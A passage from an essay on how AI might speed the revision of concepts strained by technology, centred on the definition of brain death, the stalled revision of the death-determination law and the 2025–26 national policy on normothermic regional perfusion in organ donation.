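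AI could offset some of this by shortening repairs. At the fast rate, a 15-year repair leaves fifteen concepts under repair at once, and only a three-year repair keeps the number at three. Suppose that 10 of the 30 years go to finding cases, drafting and argument, and the other 20 to winning trust, reaching agreement and passing legislation. Even if AI did all of the first group instantly, twenty concepts would still be under repair.

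### What AI could speed up

The most promising use of AI here is to find the hard cases. Neurologists noticed for years that some patients who met the criteria for brain death still regulated their water balance, before studies showed how common this was. An AI system with access to hospital records might have found the pattern much sooner. It could also look for cases before they happen, by checking whether each new machine could separate things that have always occurred together.

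AI would also help with drafting. A careful, patient reader in 1980 would probably have asked whether "irreversible" meant "cannot restart" or "will not restart". An answer then would have prevented some of today's confusion, but not all of it, because the pump also raises a doubt about "permanent". The revision stopped in 2023 because the commissioners couldn't agree on which alternative wording to adopt, not because they lacked alternatives.

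More argument may do less to repair a broken concept than people hope. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Lane (2025) compares the refrigerator with the ventilator. The refrigerator clearly made ice deliveries pointless, but the ventilator left doctors unsure what their duty of care required. Lane argues that people can make progress by inquiry only if they already agree, mostly without noticing, on what counts as following a rule in the same way as before. A disruptive technology can break that agreement. If Lane is right, even many new arguments about brain death would not give the opposing sides a shared way to judge them.

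That may be too pessimistic. People agreed on enough in 1968 and 1980 for doctors to act, and the neurologists who accept brain death seem to share a way of judging cases. An AI system could also look for compromises among people who will never agree on the theory. The revision committee considered one that would have let families who reject brain death forbid doctors from declaring it.

Legislation and trust look hardest to speed up. A revised act would have needed negotiations with legislators in all fifty states, and Bernat expected these to be much harder than they had been forty years earlier. AI could prepare each legislator's briefing overnight, but legislatures would still have to meet and vote, and some voters have religious objections that a briefing would not remove. Families also have to trust the doctor who explains the test results. A faster answer might make them more suspicious,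 especially if someone is waiting for the organs.

### Rules that changed within months

Institutions can move quickly if they regulate an action without changing the concept. In September 2025 the federal agency that oversees American transplants ordered the national transplant network to set up a group on normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), according to OPTN (2025). According to HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, the group began work in October and members received a safety notice in November. By June 2026 the group was revising draft rules. On November 6 the network's board approved the first national policy, to take effect on December 6.

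The process took about fourteen months from the order to the vote. Under the policy, surgeons are to cut openings in the vessels to the brain as well as clamp them, so any blood that gets past the clamps drains away. The policy also recommends against drugs that would hide a donor's movements. It leaves open whether the donor is dead, and Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, told NPR that the fundamental issues remain unresolved. The board also saved time by adopting the first phase as an emergency measure before the public could comment, which Morgan opposed. She doubts that the policy protects donors much better, because most surgeons were already doing both things.

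The STOC conference's new limits on submissions and the FDA's switch to requiring one main trial instead of two were also quick, because in each case a single body could change its own procedure without persuading fifty legislatures. By contrast, the Uniform Law Commission tried to change the definition itself and postponed the question.

A court could handle the copied user the faster way. It could freeze the estate for a year, forbid anyone to delete the copy, and let the wife stay in the house, without deciding whether anyone had died. An assistant could follow that order the day it arrived. The court would also have to decide who pays for the copy's computer in the meantime.
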